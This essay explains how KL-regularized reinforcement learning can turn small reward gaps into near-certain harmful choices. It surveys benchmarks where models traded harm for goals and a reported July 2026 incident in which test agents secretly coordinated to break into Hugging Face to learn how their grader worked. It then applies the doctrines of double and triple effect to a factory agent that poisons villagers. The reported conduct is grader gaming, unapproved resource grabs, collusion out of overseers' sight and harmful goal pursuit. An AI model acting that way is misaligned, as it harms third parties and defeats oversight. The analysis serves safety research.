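Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from a reference model, which is normally the same model as it was before this stage of training. A model's policy, π, is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible answer, and π_ref is the reference model's policy. Training then tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

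KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference and is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that exactly one policy maximizes this quantity:

π*(answer) = π_ref(answer) × e^(reward(answer)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof rewrites the quantity as β × (log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)). A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so no policy except π* reaches the maximum.

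Dividing the probability of a harmful answer by that of a harmless one cancels Z:

odds of harm = reference odds × e^(gap/β)

where the gap is the extra reward that the harmful answer earns. This is the rule of the gradual optimizer that Cross and colleagues describe, with 1/β in place of their optimizing power k. For a gap of 0.01, it gives these results:

| β | Odds of harm if the reference model finds both answers equally likely | Chance of harm if the reference model picks it once in 10,000 times |
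|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 0.011% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.027% |
| 0.001 | 22,000 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.0005 | 485 million to 1 | 99.998% |

The gap hardly matters at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.001 the trained model usually gives an answer that the reference model almost never gave. The reference model's low probability of harm protects the villagers at first, but this protection fails suddenly as β falls. If the harmful answer starts at 1 in 10,000, it becomes more likely than the harmless one once the gap is about nine times β. Halving β from there makes the harmless answer almost disappear.

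In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to explain why reinforcement learning makes models repetitive. They argue that the cause is the objective, which turns a linear difference in reward into an exponential difference in probability, rather than poor exploration or a badly chosen algorithm, as many researchers believe. In their example of a weak penalty, 0.001, the best policy has in effect a single solution. Their remedy raises the reward of good answers that are unlikely under the reference model, so that all good answers become about equally likely. They found that this increased variety without lowering quality in tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules.

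Their work is about variety rather than harm, and the remedy wouldn't necessarily help the village. If the grader overlooks the illness and counts dumping the waste as a good answer, the remedy would raise the probability of dumping from 1 in 10,000 to roughly that of treating the waste.

Even with a very weak penalty, the best policy is never quite an argmax. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that every option keeps some probability if the reference model gave it some. At odds of 22,000 to 1, though, the policy would almost always choose the same option as an argmax. Some developers drop the penalty altogether, and the objective is then to maximize expected reward.

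### When both answers pass

All of this assumes that the grader gives the harmful answer slightly more reward. In much of today's training it can't, because it gives only 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, as when a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. If dumping the waste and treating it both pass, they get the same reward, and the best policy keeps the reference model's odds between them, just as the optimizer of Cross and colleagues does with tied plans. GX-Chen and colleagues regard this as a defect, since good but unusual answers stay unusual, but it is good for the villagers because the odds of dumping over treatment don't rise.

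Dymetman shows that the best policy in this case approaches a filtered version of the reference model as β falls towards zero. This filtered version never gives a failing answer and keeps the reference model's relative proportions among passing answers.

A small margin can still affect the model's choice through the pass rate, depending on why answers fail. Suppose that plans with dumping pass 90 per cent of the time and plans with treatment 89 per cent. If the failures are the model's own mistakes, training can remove the faulty versions of both plans, and the filtered policy then favours dumping by a factor of only 90/89, or about 1.01. But if the failures come from chance events that the model can't control, such as a power cut, training can't filter them out. Dumping then has an expected reward 0.01 higher than treatment, and at β = 0.001 the formula multiplies its odds by about 22,000.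 So a pass/fail grader removes small margins in puzzles with fixed answers, but not necessarily in tasks where chance affects the result, such as running a factory.

### Training that favours one winner

The formula describes the best possible policy, which a real network may not reach. Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, three of them valid. The ideal filtered policy gives the valid answers with probabilities of 20, 44 and 36 per cent, but the network in the example can't represent that policy and can only learn one of two others. The first stays close to the ideal proportions but gives an invalid answer 7 per cent of the time. The second is invalid only 2 per cent of the time but gives the same answer in 88 per cent of cases. If the penalty is weak enough, the second policy scores higher on the objective. Dymetman argues that this is how training on pass-or-fail rewards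 produces networks that keep repeating a few answers, even though the ideal policy would keep all the valid ones.

Training may also concentrate on one answer because of how it gets there. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, follow the probabilities during an idealized training run in which the algorithm steadily increases expected reward. For any two outcomes i and j,

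rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Because each advantage is multiplied by p, outcomes that are already common get a larger push.

Suppose the factory's model writes a plan to treat the waste 50 per cent of the time, a plan to dump it 30 per cent of the time and an unusable plan the other 20 per cent. Treatment and dumping each earn a reward of 1, and the unusable plan earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so treatment and dumping both have an advantage of 0.2. Treatment gets a push of 0.10 (0.5 × 0.2), while dumping gets only 0.06 (0.3 × 0.2). Treatment's lead therefore grows, even though the grader gives both plans the same score. If dumping had started out more common, its lead would have grown instead.

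Sinha and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with several equally good destinations. They trained an agent with GRPO, a standard algorithm that samples a group of answers and reinforces those that beat the group's average. Most runs ended at a single destination, even with a bonus for varied behaviour. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred, the agent visited all the destinations. They report that this change also reduced this kind of collapse in reasoning tasks and molecule design. They call collapse inevitable when training maximizes expected reward. That seems too strong for training with a penalty, which changes the objective and, by Dymetman's proof, gives a single best split of probability among tied answers.

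Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar conclusion about GRPO without a penalty. In their mathematical model, training eliminates every correct answer except the one that was most likely at the start. Their results on graders that make mistakes bear more directly on small margins. If the grader passes good answers at a higher rate than bad ones, the bad answers disappear. If it passes bad answers at a higher rate, they take over. The size of the difference affects only how fast this happens. Rad and colleagues also trained a small language model to write Python code with a deliberately unreliable grader. As predicted, the model's accuracy rose when the grader favored good answers and fell when it favored bad ones.

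If a grader passes dumping, the bad answer, 90 per cent of the time and treatment 89 per cent, the difference is −0.01. In the theoretical model, dumping eventually takes over at that difference, and would do so even at −0.0001, but this can take a very long time. The rate of change is proportional to p²(1 − p)², where p is the probability of a bad answer. When one plan in 10,000 involves dumping, its share grows about six million times more slowly than when half of them do. A training run of ordinary length might never get near the 69 per cent in the table. The AI system also has to try an answer before training can reinforce it, and 1,000 attempts have less than a 10 per cent chance of including one that turns up once in 10,000.

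Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, study whole strategies instead of single answers. They treat answers that training tends to reinforce or suppress together as one strategy, which in mathematics corresponds roughly to one method of solving a problem. They prove that, under certain conditions, common training methods move nearly all the probability onto one strategy. In their experiments on two families of models, accuracy first improved and then suddenly dropped with five different training recipes, two of which included a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

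Another of their theorems generalizes the calculation for the village. For any fixed penalty, the best policy puts almost all its probability on the strategy with the highest reward if that strategy's lead is large enough relative to β. If two strategies start out equally likely, the better one gets 99 per cent of the probability when its lead is about 4.6β, so a lead of 0.01 is enough once β is below roughly 0.002.

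None of these training experiments offered the model a harmful strategy that earned slightly more reward than a harmless one. They make it credible that training can turn an answer's slight lead into near certainty, but that lead may be in reward or only in how common the answer already was. If it is in how common the answer was, training would reinforce whatever the reference model usually does, and most models presumably don't usually choose harmful plans.

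### Tests that set harm against a task

Other researchers study how models behave after training. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) puts models in charge of invented organizations such as farms, hospitals and insurers. Each model must choose between an option that achieves its goal but harms people and one that achieves less but harms nobody. In the control scenarios, the harm falls on cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture instead of people. The benchmark has 1,428 scenarios involving harm to people and 1,012 controls. Simhi and colleagues also ran the test with an added instruction to achieve the goal because "nothing else matters."

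| Model | Chose the harmless option | Chose it with the added instruction | Chose the goal when only objects were at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 1% | 98% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 21% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 9% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 1% | 85% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 76% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 90% | 13% |

A maximizer that gave harm no weight would score 0 in the first column of results and 100 in the last. The smallest model comes close to those scores. Claude Sonnet 4 is near the opposite extreme and usually gave up its goal even to protect furniture. The failures don't seem to come from ignorance of the harm, because all the models rated the harmful options as more harmful when asked. With the added instruction, which in effect tells a model to give harm no weight, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from sparing people more than half the time to almost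 never sparing them.

ManagerBench varied both the size of the gain (10 or 50 per cent) and the share of people harmed (5 or 15 per cent). Every model chose the harmful option less often when it would hurt more people. GPT-4o, Gemini and the Qwen models chose it more often when the gain was larger, while the size of the gain made little difference to how often GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it.

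The factory's maximizer would choose harm at either gain, however many people got hurt. Most of these models instead appear to weigh harm against benefit, though some give the harm very little weight. The benchmark can't show whether a model would do harm for almost nothing, because even its smaller gain, 10 per cent, is a thousand times the factory's gain of 0.01 in 100.

The design of the scenarios also makes the results harder to interpret. The scenarios describe the harm as small and hard to trace, include a threat of termination or some other incentive, and mention that competitors already do the same. The model can't propose a third option, and a refusal counts as a failure. Simhi and colleagues tested the models in August and September 2025, so the scores don't describe the leading models of late 2026.

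*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) avoids some of these problems by giving agents ordinary office work on a computer. In one of seven tasks, an agent has to keep a cloud service running on a limited budget. It can ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each task comes in eight versions that change one circumstance at a time. Ten models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

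Comparing the versions helps to show why the agents took them:

| What the researchers changed | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden and useful, official route open | 1.9% |
| The same, but with the official route blocked | 17.6% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |

The last two rows are evidence against pure habit, because agents mostly left the shortcut alone when it did nothing for the task. But they compare only a useful shortcut with a useless one, not different degrees of usefulness. The first two rows bear more directly on small gains. When the official route was open, agents completed nearly every task, so the shortcut could add little, and they seldom took it. They took it about nine times as often when it was the only way to finish. Describing the task as critical made no difference. An agent that took every useful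 shortcut, however slight the benefit, would have taken far more of them when the official route was open.

In some cases, the agents misjudged what they were allowed to do. Vague rules raised the rate of shortcuts by 4.8 percentage points compared with clear ones. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on the tasks where shortcuts were most common, a reminder of the policy cut them from 13 of 18 runs to 4. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and later analysis traced much of that behaviour to ambiguous instructions. Yet in 69 of the 83 shortcuts that a review of the transcripts confirmed, the agent had opened the relevant policy or a similar document before acting, though it may have misunderstood what it read.

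Agents can cause harm without anyone suggesting it. In the simulated economies of *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), GPT-5.4 committed violations in 11.4 per cent of cases when it was pursuing its task unprompted, and in 11.3 per cent when a user asked for a violation. Requests had a much larger effect on other models. But in *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents ran coffee roasters with instructions to maximize net income, and none of them messaged its rival. If a price agreement would have been profitable, this suggests that instructions to maximize don't always produce a maximizer, because some maximizers would surely have explored one.

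*MemeEconomy* (2026) found that agents under pressure to survive chose harmful actions even though these had the lower expected value in every round. The agents traded memes in a simulated market where harmful content risked removal, and their prompt disclosed this risk. Some still chose harm from the first round, and the more ethical agents earned more. The agents that chose harm may have overestimated the gain, or they may have learned to associate desperate circumstances with ruthless behaviour.

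Evidence also suggests that harm counts against an option even when nobody asks the model to consider it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared models' essays, translations and other work on the same tasks when the outcome would serve a harmful cause and when it would not. Judges preferred the work for the harmful cause only 40.5 per cent of the time, when equal quality would give 50. The effect was strongest for grant abstracts and too small to be certain for incident reports. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the causes tested, so models may be less reluctant about harms that nobody thought to include in training, such as illness on a road to a factory.

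A sharper test would keep the harm fixed and shrink the gain to zero, then make it slightly negative. A strict maximizer would switch abruptly at zero from choosing the harmful plan to rejecting it. A policy that followed the exponential formula would change gradually, with the log-odds of choosing the harmful plan falling linearly as the gain shrank. A model acting from habit would keep choosing the harmful plan even when the gain was negative, as the agents in *MemeEconomy* did. ManagerBench uses only two gains, and *Instrumental Choices* varies usefulness only between on and off, so neither can distinguish a strict maximizer from a policy that follows the exponential formula.

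### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

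The agents may have seen clues about a grading program as a large return for breaking into a company, though an outsider would see them as a very small one. An agent with an impossible exercise could pass only by fooling the grader, so the attack offered some chance of turning a fail into a pass, which is the largest gain a pass-or-fail test allows. The case therefore resembles the blocked route in *Instrumental Choices* more than the factory's choice between 100.00 and 100.01. The gain may not have been real, however, because OpenAI, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, had never switched on the check that the agents wanted to get past.

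The agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, so a mistake about what they were allowed to do is a poor explanation for why they joined. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others. This is hard to reconcile with each agent maximizing its own score, although those organizing the experiments often recruited agents with little left to lose.

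It is harder to rule out that the agents were acting from a learned habit. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Redwood Research, Greenblatt's employer, notes that according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If cheating together had sometimes earned reward during training, the agents might have done it again in the July test without working out what they would gain.

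The evidence about motives also has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the models involved in the attack, as Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out part of what drives its choices.

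The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, which had documented 44 earlier cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, has asked for deeper investigations of such incidents. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. The experts could then put the same agents in the same situation, but with nothing to gain from an attack. If the agents still attacked, habit would be a better explanation than the pursuit of a higher score.

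## Is harm that only tips the choice a means?

In plan B, the factory saves power by dumping its waste, and the villagers' illness is clearly a side effect. In plan C, the illness keeps them off the road and raises output from 100.00 units to 100.01, just enough to tip the choice from plan A, which harms nobody, to plan C. Philosophers have argued for decades about which harms an agent intends, mostly in discussions of war and medicine, and several of their tests apply to the factory.

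### Double effect and the two bombers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the doctrine of double effect to Thomas Aquinas, who used it to explain why a person may kill an attacker in self-defence. The person intends to save his own life and does not intend the attacker's death. Aquinas added that using more force than necessary is still wrong. Later versions usually set four conditions. The act must not be wrong in itself, the agent must not intend the bad effect, the bad effect must not produce the good one, and the good must be large enough to justify the bad. Traditional Catholic versions never allow killing an innocent person as a means, but secular versions may be less strict.

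In the usual version of the bomber example, the terror bomber kills children to frighten the enemy, while the tactical bomber (sometimes called the strategic bomber) destroys a munitions plant with children nearby. The tactical bomber may have thought hard about the children before setting out, as in the version in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, but their deaths are still only an expected side effect. Roughley, in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, describes such an agent as choosing a total package, here the destroyed plant and the children's deaths. The bomber aims at the plant's destruction and accepts the deaths, as a drinker who wants to get drunk accepts the risk of a hangover.

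Whether a bomber uses harm as a means doesn't depend on where the bombs land. Frances Kamm, in *Failures of Just War Theory* (2004), imagines a terror bomber who lacks the fuel to reach the children and bombs a munitions building instead, because its explosion will kill them. From the ground this looks exactly like tactical bombing, but the two bombers differ in what they want the explosion to do.

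The factory's plans B and C are both wrong under the doctrine of double effect. Even unintended harm needs a proportionate reason, and plausible versions of the doctrine also require the agent to look for less harmful alternatives. A hundredth of a unit of output doesn't justify making a village ill, and plan A was available. It still matters whether plan C's harm is a means, because the answer affects what else the agent would do, for example to a doctor who tried to cure the villagers.

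### Four tests

Four questions separate the terror bomber from the tactical bomber. The factory's plans give these answers:

| Test | Terror bomber | Tactical bomber | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm in the causal chain to the goal? | Yes | No | No | Yes, for the last 0.01 |
| Would the plan fail without the harm? | Yes | No | No | Output would fall to 100.00 |
| Does the harm play the roles of an intention? | Yes | No | No | Yes, up to a cost of 0.01 |
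| Does the harm explain why the agent chose this plan? | Yes | No | No | Yes |

In *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, Delaney (2006) describes the causal-chain test as standard. Under this test, part of a plan is a means if it helps to cause the end or an earlier stage that leads to the end. For the terror bomber, the children's deaths are a means because they demoralize the enemy. The illness in plan C is also a means, because it helps to produce the last 0.01 units, but in plan B it leads to nothing the agent can use.

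Someone could object that the agent in plan C only needs an empty road. If all the villagers went on holiday, the trucks would run just as fast. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised a similar objection about the terror bomber, who only needs the children to look dead until the war is over. Delaney replies that something has to make them look dead, and this bomber does it by killing them rather than by using holograms or drugs. The same reply works for plan C, because the agent uses illness to empty the road.

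The reply wouldn't work if the waste smelled so bad that the villagers stayed indoors, and also made them ill. The smell alone would then clear the road, and the illness would play no causal part. Delaney discusses a similar case by Mark Johnston, in which an enemy inside a fortress will surrender on seeing nuclear explosions over towns on a video screen. The explosions alone persuade the enemy, so the deaths play no part. Delaney suggests that some harms are so close to the means that a rational agent can't intend one without the other, but he admits that nobody has made "close" precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of closeness and reports no clear solution. Plan C mostly avoids the problem, because the illness itself clears the road.

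For harm to be a means, the agent also has to expect it to help. Roughley describes a bomber who attacks a munitions depot to shorten the war. The enemy surrenders, but only because the attack killed children, and their deaths weren't part of his plan. In plan C, the agent knows how the illness will help its trucks. Otherwise it would have no reason to prefer plan C to plan A.

It is less clear whether plan C would fail without the harm. The terror bomber achieves nothing if the children survive, but if the villagers stay healthy, the factory still produces 99.99 per cent of what it would have produced, which may or may not count as failure.

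Philosophers often make this question more precise with the Counterfactual Test, which Kamm describes but doesn't accept as reliable. Under this test, if the act would not cause the harm and everything else stayed the same, an agent who intends the harm would have a reason not to act, and an agent who merely foresees it would not. In plan B, the agent would still dump the waste. Plan C gives an odd result because without the illness it ties with plan A, so the agent loses its reason to release the waste without gaining a reason not to.

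The oddity comes from the exact tie. Suppose releasing the waste used 0.001 units more than treating it. Plan C would then yield 100.009 with the illness and 99.999 without it. An agent that expected the villagers to stay healthy would have a reason to treat the waste, and the test would put plan C in the same group as terror bombing.

Another approach looks at how an agent's intentions affect its planning. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) describes three roles of intention that Kamm takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent who intends a result looks for means to bring it about, tries another way if one fails, and rules out intentions that would conflict with the result.

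The agent in plan C does all of this, up to a point. Suppose that some of the villagers boil their water and stay well, which removes part of the extra 0.01 units. A maximizer will look for another way to make them ill, provided that doing so uses less output than it would recover. If it had been considering selling water filters to the village at a small profit, it will drop the idea if keeping the villagers healthy would lose more than the filters earn. Under plan B it would have no reason to respond to the boiling, and it would sell the filters. Illness therefore plays the roles of an intention in plan C, but the agent will give up at most 0.01 units to bring it about.

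The budget shows in the agent's behavior only if the agent has further options. A simple system that could only choose A, B or C could never try again or rule out a conflicting plan. But it would still have the same utility function, and would act on it if it had more options.

The illness clearly passes the test of why the agent chose this plan, since only the illness and the clear road make plan C better than plan A. But according to Kamm, a harm can explain a choice without the agent intending it, so passing this test isn't conclusive.

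People's immediate reactions to such cases are not very reliable either. Joshua Knobe's research, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. Someone might say that a man who diverts a runaway trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower intends the workman's death, while a man who does so to save five people merely foresees it. The workman's death contributes nothing to the rescue in either case. Poisoning a village for 0.01 units is closer to the wildflower case, so people may be tempted to call even plan B's harm intentional. Delaney calls it "backsolving" when someone decides that an action is wrong and then sorts its effects into intended and foreseen to match.

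### Is the goal "the most" or "about a hundred"?

Plan C's illness can be called a means because it causes extra output, and the agent chooses the plan for that output. If plan B isn't available and the agent's goal is the most output, it can't reach that goal while the villagers are well. Similarly, a runner who trips his rival and wins by a hundredth of a second has used the trip to win, even though his training accounts for nearly all of his speed.

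But 100.00 of the 100.01 units have nothing to do with the illness. On this view, the agent is running a factory, and the clear road is a bonus that determines how it disposes of the waste. Similarly, a woman who takes the coast road to work for the view is still driving to get to work.

The comparison with the commuter helps less than it seems to, because she did take the coast road to see the sea, even though the view wasn't why she drove to work. Similarly, the agent runs the factory for the 100 units, but it releases the waste, rather than treating it, to gain the last 0.01. Releasing the waste is what makes people ill, so the purpose of that choice matters more here than the purpose of running the factory.

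The two sides disagree about the goal. If the goal is the most output, plan A falls short and the illness makes up the difference. If the goal is about a hundred units, plan A already achieves it and the agent doesn't need what the illness adds, but then it also has no reason to prefer plan C. Anyone who calls the illness a bonus has to explain why the agent chose plan C, and the obvious explanation is that it also wanted slightly more output and the illness was a means to get it.

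One could find out which goal an agent has by offering it another plan. Suppose a better engine would raise output to 100.005 units and leave the villagers healthy. An agent that wants about a hundred units would be content with the engine, but a maximizer would still choose plan C for the extra 0.005 units.

The factory's agent is by stipulation a maximizer whose utility equals output, so its goal is "the most" rather than "about a hundred," which would describe an agent that accepts any plan above a threshold. The maximizer doesn't treat 100.00 as a failure, because its utility rises smoothly with output. But this doesn't support the view that the illness is a bonus, because every hundredth of a unit adds the same amount to the agent's utility, and the last one is as much a part of its goal as any other.

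It is harder to tell what a trained AI system is trying to achieve, because it may have learned habits that don't amount to a goal. If it chose plan C out of habit, the illness might not be a means to anything.

### Kamm's doctrine of triple effect

Kamm argues that a harm can be a condition of someone's action without the person intending it. Her doctrine of triple effect distinguishes between acting *because* an effect will occur and acting *in order that* it will occur. She illustrates this with her Party case, which Liao retells. You want to give a party in order to have fun, but it will make a big mess, and you won't give it if you have to clean up alone. You then realize that your friends will feel indebted to you and help. You give the party because they will feel indebted, but you don't give it in order to make them feel indebted.

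The doctrine of triple effect allows some harms that double effect seems to forbid. According to the formulation quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Kamm's *Intricate Ethics*, a greater good may justify a lesser evil if the agent acts on condition that the evil will occur but does not intend it. Kamm therefore rejects the familiar principle that a rational agent must intend the means to its end. She also rejects the Counterfactual Test, which counts an effect as intended if the agent would not have acted without it. If you would call off a party unless your friends were going to feel indebted, the test would wrongly imply that you intended their bad feelings.

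Kamm's Munitions Grief case, which she outlines in a note to her article on war, applies the idea to bombing. A bomber destroys a munitions plant and kills children nearby. Their parents would normally rebuild the plant at once, but they are too grief-stricken to do so. Without the deaths, the bombing would be useless, because the plant would soon be working again. Still, the explosion destroys the plant, and the deaths only keep it from being rebuilt. Kamm thinks harm that sustains a good in this way is morally different from harm that produces it, as when terror makes an enemy surrender.

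The most disputed example is the Loop case. In the standard trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and somebody can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people think diverting it is permissible, and double effect can explain why, because the five would be safe even if the side track were empty. Judith Jarvis Thomson made the side track loop back towards the five, so that if it were empty, the trolley would go round and kill them from behind. In the set-up as *Triple effect, looping trolley and felix culpa* (Pruss 2022) describes it, the trolley stops only because the person on the side track is big enough to stop it. Thomson thought that diverting the trolley was still permissible, and asked what difference an extra bit of track could make. If whoever diverts the trolley intends it to hit that person, double effect gives the wrong answer.

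Kamm solves this by dividing the danger in two. The trolley is heading for the five from the front, and diverting it removes that threat. Diverting it also creates a new threat, because the trolley will now come at them from behind, but the collision with the man stops it. In her view, the person diverts the trolley because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him.

She supports this with Bratman's roles, as Liao explains. The person doesn't look for ways to hit the man, and only notices that the trolley will hit him if diverted. The person also doesn't have to be willing to try again. Suppose the trolley would jump over the man unless somebody gave it an extra push. Anyone who pushed it would clearly intend the collision, but a person can be willing to divert the trolley and unwilling to push it. The person can also consistently divert the trolley and then try to pull the man off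 the track. If the rescue succeeds, the five are no worse off than if the trolley hadn't been diverted, and they at least had a chance.

Masek (2010), in *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect*, draws on Kamm's work to distinguish intended effects from effects that motivate an action, but he defends the older doctrine. Under his strict definition, an agent intends an effect if it is the agent's end, or if the agent believes it belongs to the causal sequence that will result in that end. Whether the agent that chooses plan C intends the illness therefore depends on its end. If the end is the most output, the illness belongs to the causal sequence, so the agent intends it. If the end is about a hundred units, the illness is outside the sequence and at most motivates the choice.

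Masek thinks the distinction matters morally because whether an action is permissible depends partly on how it forms the agent's character. This reason doesn't apply well to a maximizer with a fixed utility function, whose goals stay the same whatever it does. It might apply to an AI system in training, since training can reinforce what the system does.

### Critics of triple effect

Liao accepts for the sake of argument that acting because of an effect differs from acting in order to produce it, but denies that this helps with the Loop case. In the Party case, having fun is a believable goal, and the friends' indebtedness only stops the mess from spoiling it. In the Loop case, Kamm needs the goal to be keeping the trolley from hitting the five from the front. But someone who wants to save the five wouldn't care which side the trolley comes from, since a collision from behind would be just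 as deadly and could even happen sooner. The goal is more naturally described as saving the five, which requires hitting the man.

Liao also thinks Kamm's version of Bratman's roles excludes obvious cases of intention. Suppose your mortal enemy, who is deathly allergic to nuts, asks you at a party to pass him a tray, unaware that it contains nuts. You pass it because he is your enemy. You intend to kill him, even though you didn't look for a way to do it and might have no plan to try again if he decides not to eat the nuts.

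Even if the distinction holds, Liao doubts that it makes a moral difference. He imagines that you invite a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant to have a good time. You know that the friend will insist on paying, and you wouldn't go otherwise. You don't invite him in order to make him pay, but you seem to be taking advantage of him. Liao thinks this would be true even if you had resolved to pay if necessary and had at first refused your friend's offer.

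Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, holds that the person who diverts the trolley in the Loop case intends to hit the man. Kamm (2008), in *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics*, reports that Otsuka originally argued for this from a variant of the case, but dropped that argument because his judgments about such variants didn't settle what to say about the original. She adds that Otsuka concedes her point about rescue can still be used against his view, though he didn't give the view up.

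Kamm also defends the narrow goal that Liao finds implausible, although she calls it unrealistic herself. A person could want only to turn the trolley off its present course, and be willing to do so only because the five will end up safe. This shows that someone could divert the trolley without intending the collision, but not that an ordinary rescuer would have this goal.

Liao seems to be right about the ordinary rescuer. His objection also applies to the view that plan C's illness is a bonus, because "about a hundred units" is a convenient description of the agent's goal, just as "not from the front" is. Both leave out the part of the goal that the harm serves, and the agent cares about that part as much as the rest.

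### Does triple effect cover plan C?

Even if Kamm is right about all three of her cases, they differ from plan C. In each of them, the agent already has a reason to act, and the harm removes something that would otherwise defeat that reason. The host wants the fun of the party, the bomber wants to destroy the munitions, and the rescuer wants to turn the trolley away from the five. In plan C, the illness is the agent's only reason to release the waste.

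Kamm relies on this difference herself. In reply to another critic, Alastair Norcross, she discusses a case where speeding up a trolley helps the five only because the trolley then hits somebody. The extra speed has no purpose apart from the collision, so she doesn't treat the case like Loop. She then changes the case so that the faster trolley jumps over the five and hits a person on the other side, which stops it from looping back. Now the extra speed has a purpose of its own, even though the trolley would come back and defeat that purpose if it didn't hit anyone. Releasing the waste in plan C is like speeding up the trolley in Norcross's original case.

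A plan D would fit Kamm's doctrine better. Suppose dumping the waste saves power worth 0.01 units, as in plan B, but healthy villagers would block the road in protest, which would cost 0.02. Output would then be 99.99, less than if the factory treated the waste. But the waste makes the villagers too ill to protest, so output is 100.01. The agent wants to dump the waste to save power, and the illness prevents a protest that would make dumping pointless. Kamm could say that the agent dumps the waste because the villagers will fall ill, but not in order to make them ill.

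That is hard to maintain for a maximizer, because it would work to bring about the harm if the harm didn't happen on its own. If the villagers turned out to be healthier than expected after the factory had dumped its waste, output would drop from 100.01 to 99.99, and the agent would use up to 0.02 units of output to make them ill. It wouldn't try to cure them, either. Kamm's host and rescuer can welcome an effect without being willing to work for it. But if more illness means more expected output, a maximizer will work to cause illness whenever that uses less output than it gains, so it behaves as though it intended the illness. Triple effect may describe people who limit what they will do to get a result, but a maximizer has such a limit only if its utility function contains one.

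Kamm discusses a case in which deaths tip a choice by adding a gain, but she doesn't apply triple effect to it. In her article on war, a country could permissibly bomb a munitions plant to win a few battles, but holds back to spare the people nearby. It then learns that their deaths would terrify the enemy into surrendering, and bombs the plant for that reason. Kamm describes this as bombing in order to use terror. She thinks the bombing is still permissible, because destroying the munitions would already have justified the deaths. But the 100 units in Plan C don't justify releasing the waste, because the factory can make them without hurting anyone.

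Plan C still resembles the Party case in one way. Kamm answers the charge that the host exploits the guests by pointing out that the guests only clean up a mess they made, so they don't leave the host better off than if they had never come. Likewise, the villagers' illness only removes the traffic they cause. If the village had never existed, the road would be clear and output would be 100.01. By contrast, if there were no children, the terror bomber couldn't frighten the enemy by killing them.

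This may matter to the ethics of plan C. Kamm explains that Warren Quinn thought harming people as a means is especially objectionable when it treats them as available to be used for someone's profit. The factory treats the villagers as an obstruction, not as something to use, but that doesn't make their illness a side effect. If a man shoots a stranger who is blocking a doorway, he shoots him as a means of getting through, even though he could have got through just as well if the stranger had never been there.

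### Does a small contribution make harm less of a means?

If the clear road added 50 units of output instead of 0.01, almost everyone would agree that the illness was a means. As that gain shrinks to 0.01, the illness still affects output in the same way and is still the agent's only reason to choose plan C over plan A, so there is no obvious point at which it becomes a side effect. If the gain were exactly zero, the illness would no longer be a means, but the agent would also have no reason to prefer plan C.

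An agent can intend a harm even if it is only weakly committed to it. In Liao's example, the person who passes the nuts would do nothing more to kill their mortal enemy, but still intends the enemy's death. It could be argued that intention comes in degrees, because an agent that would drop a harm to save 0.01 units is hardly committed to it. But the size of the gain determines how much the agent would give up to bring about the harm. A small gain is a reason to call the harm a less important means, but the harm is still fully a means.

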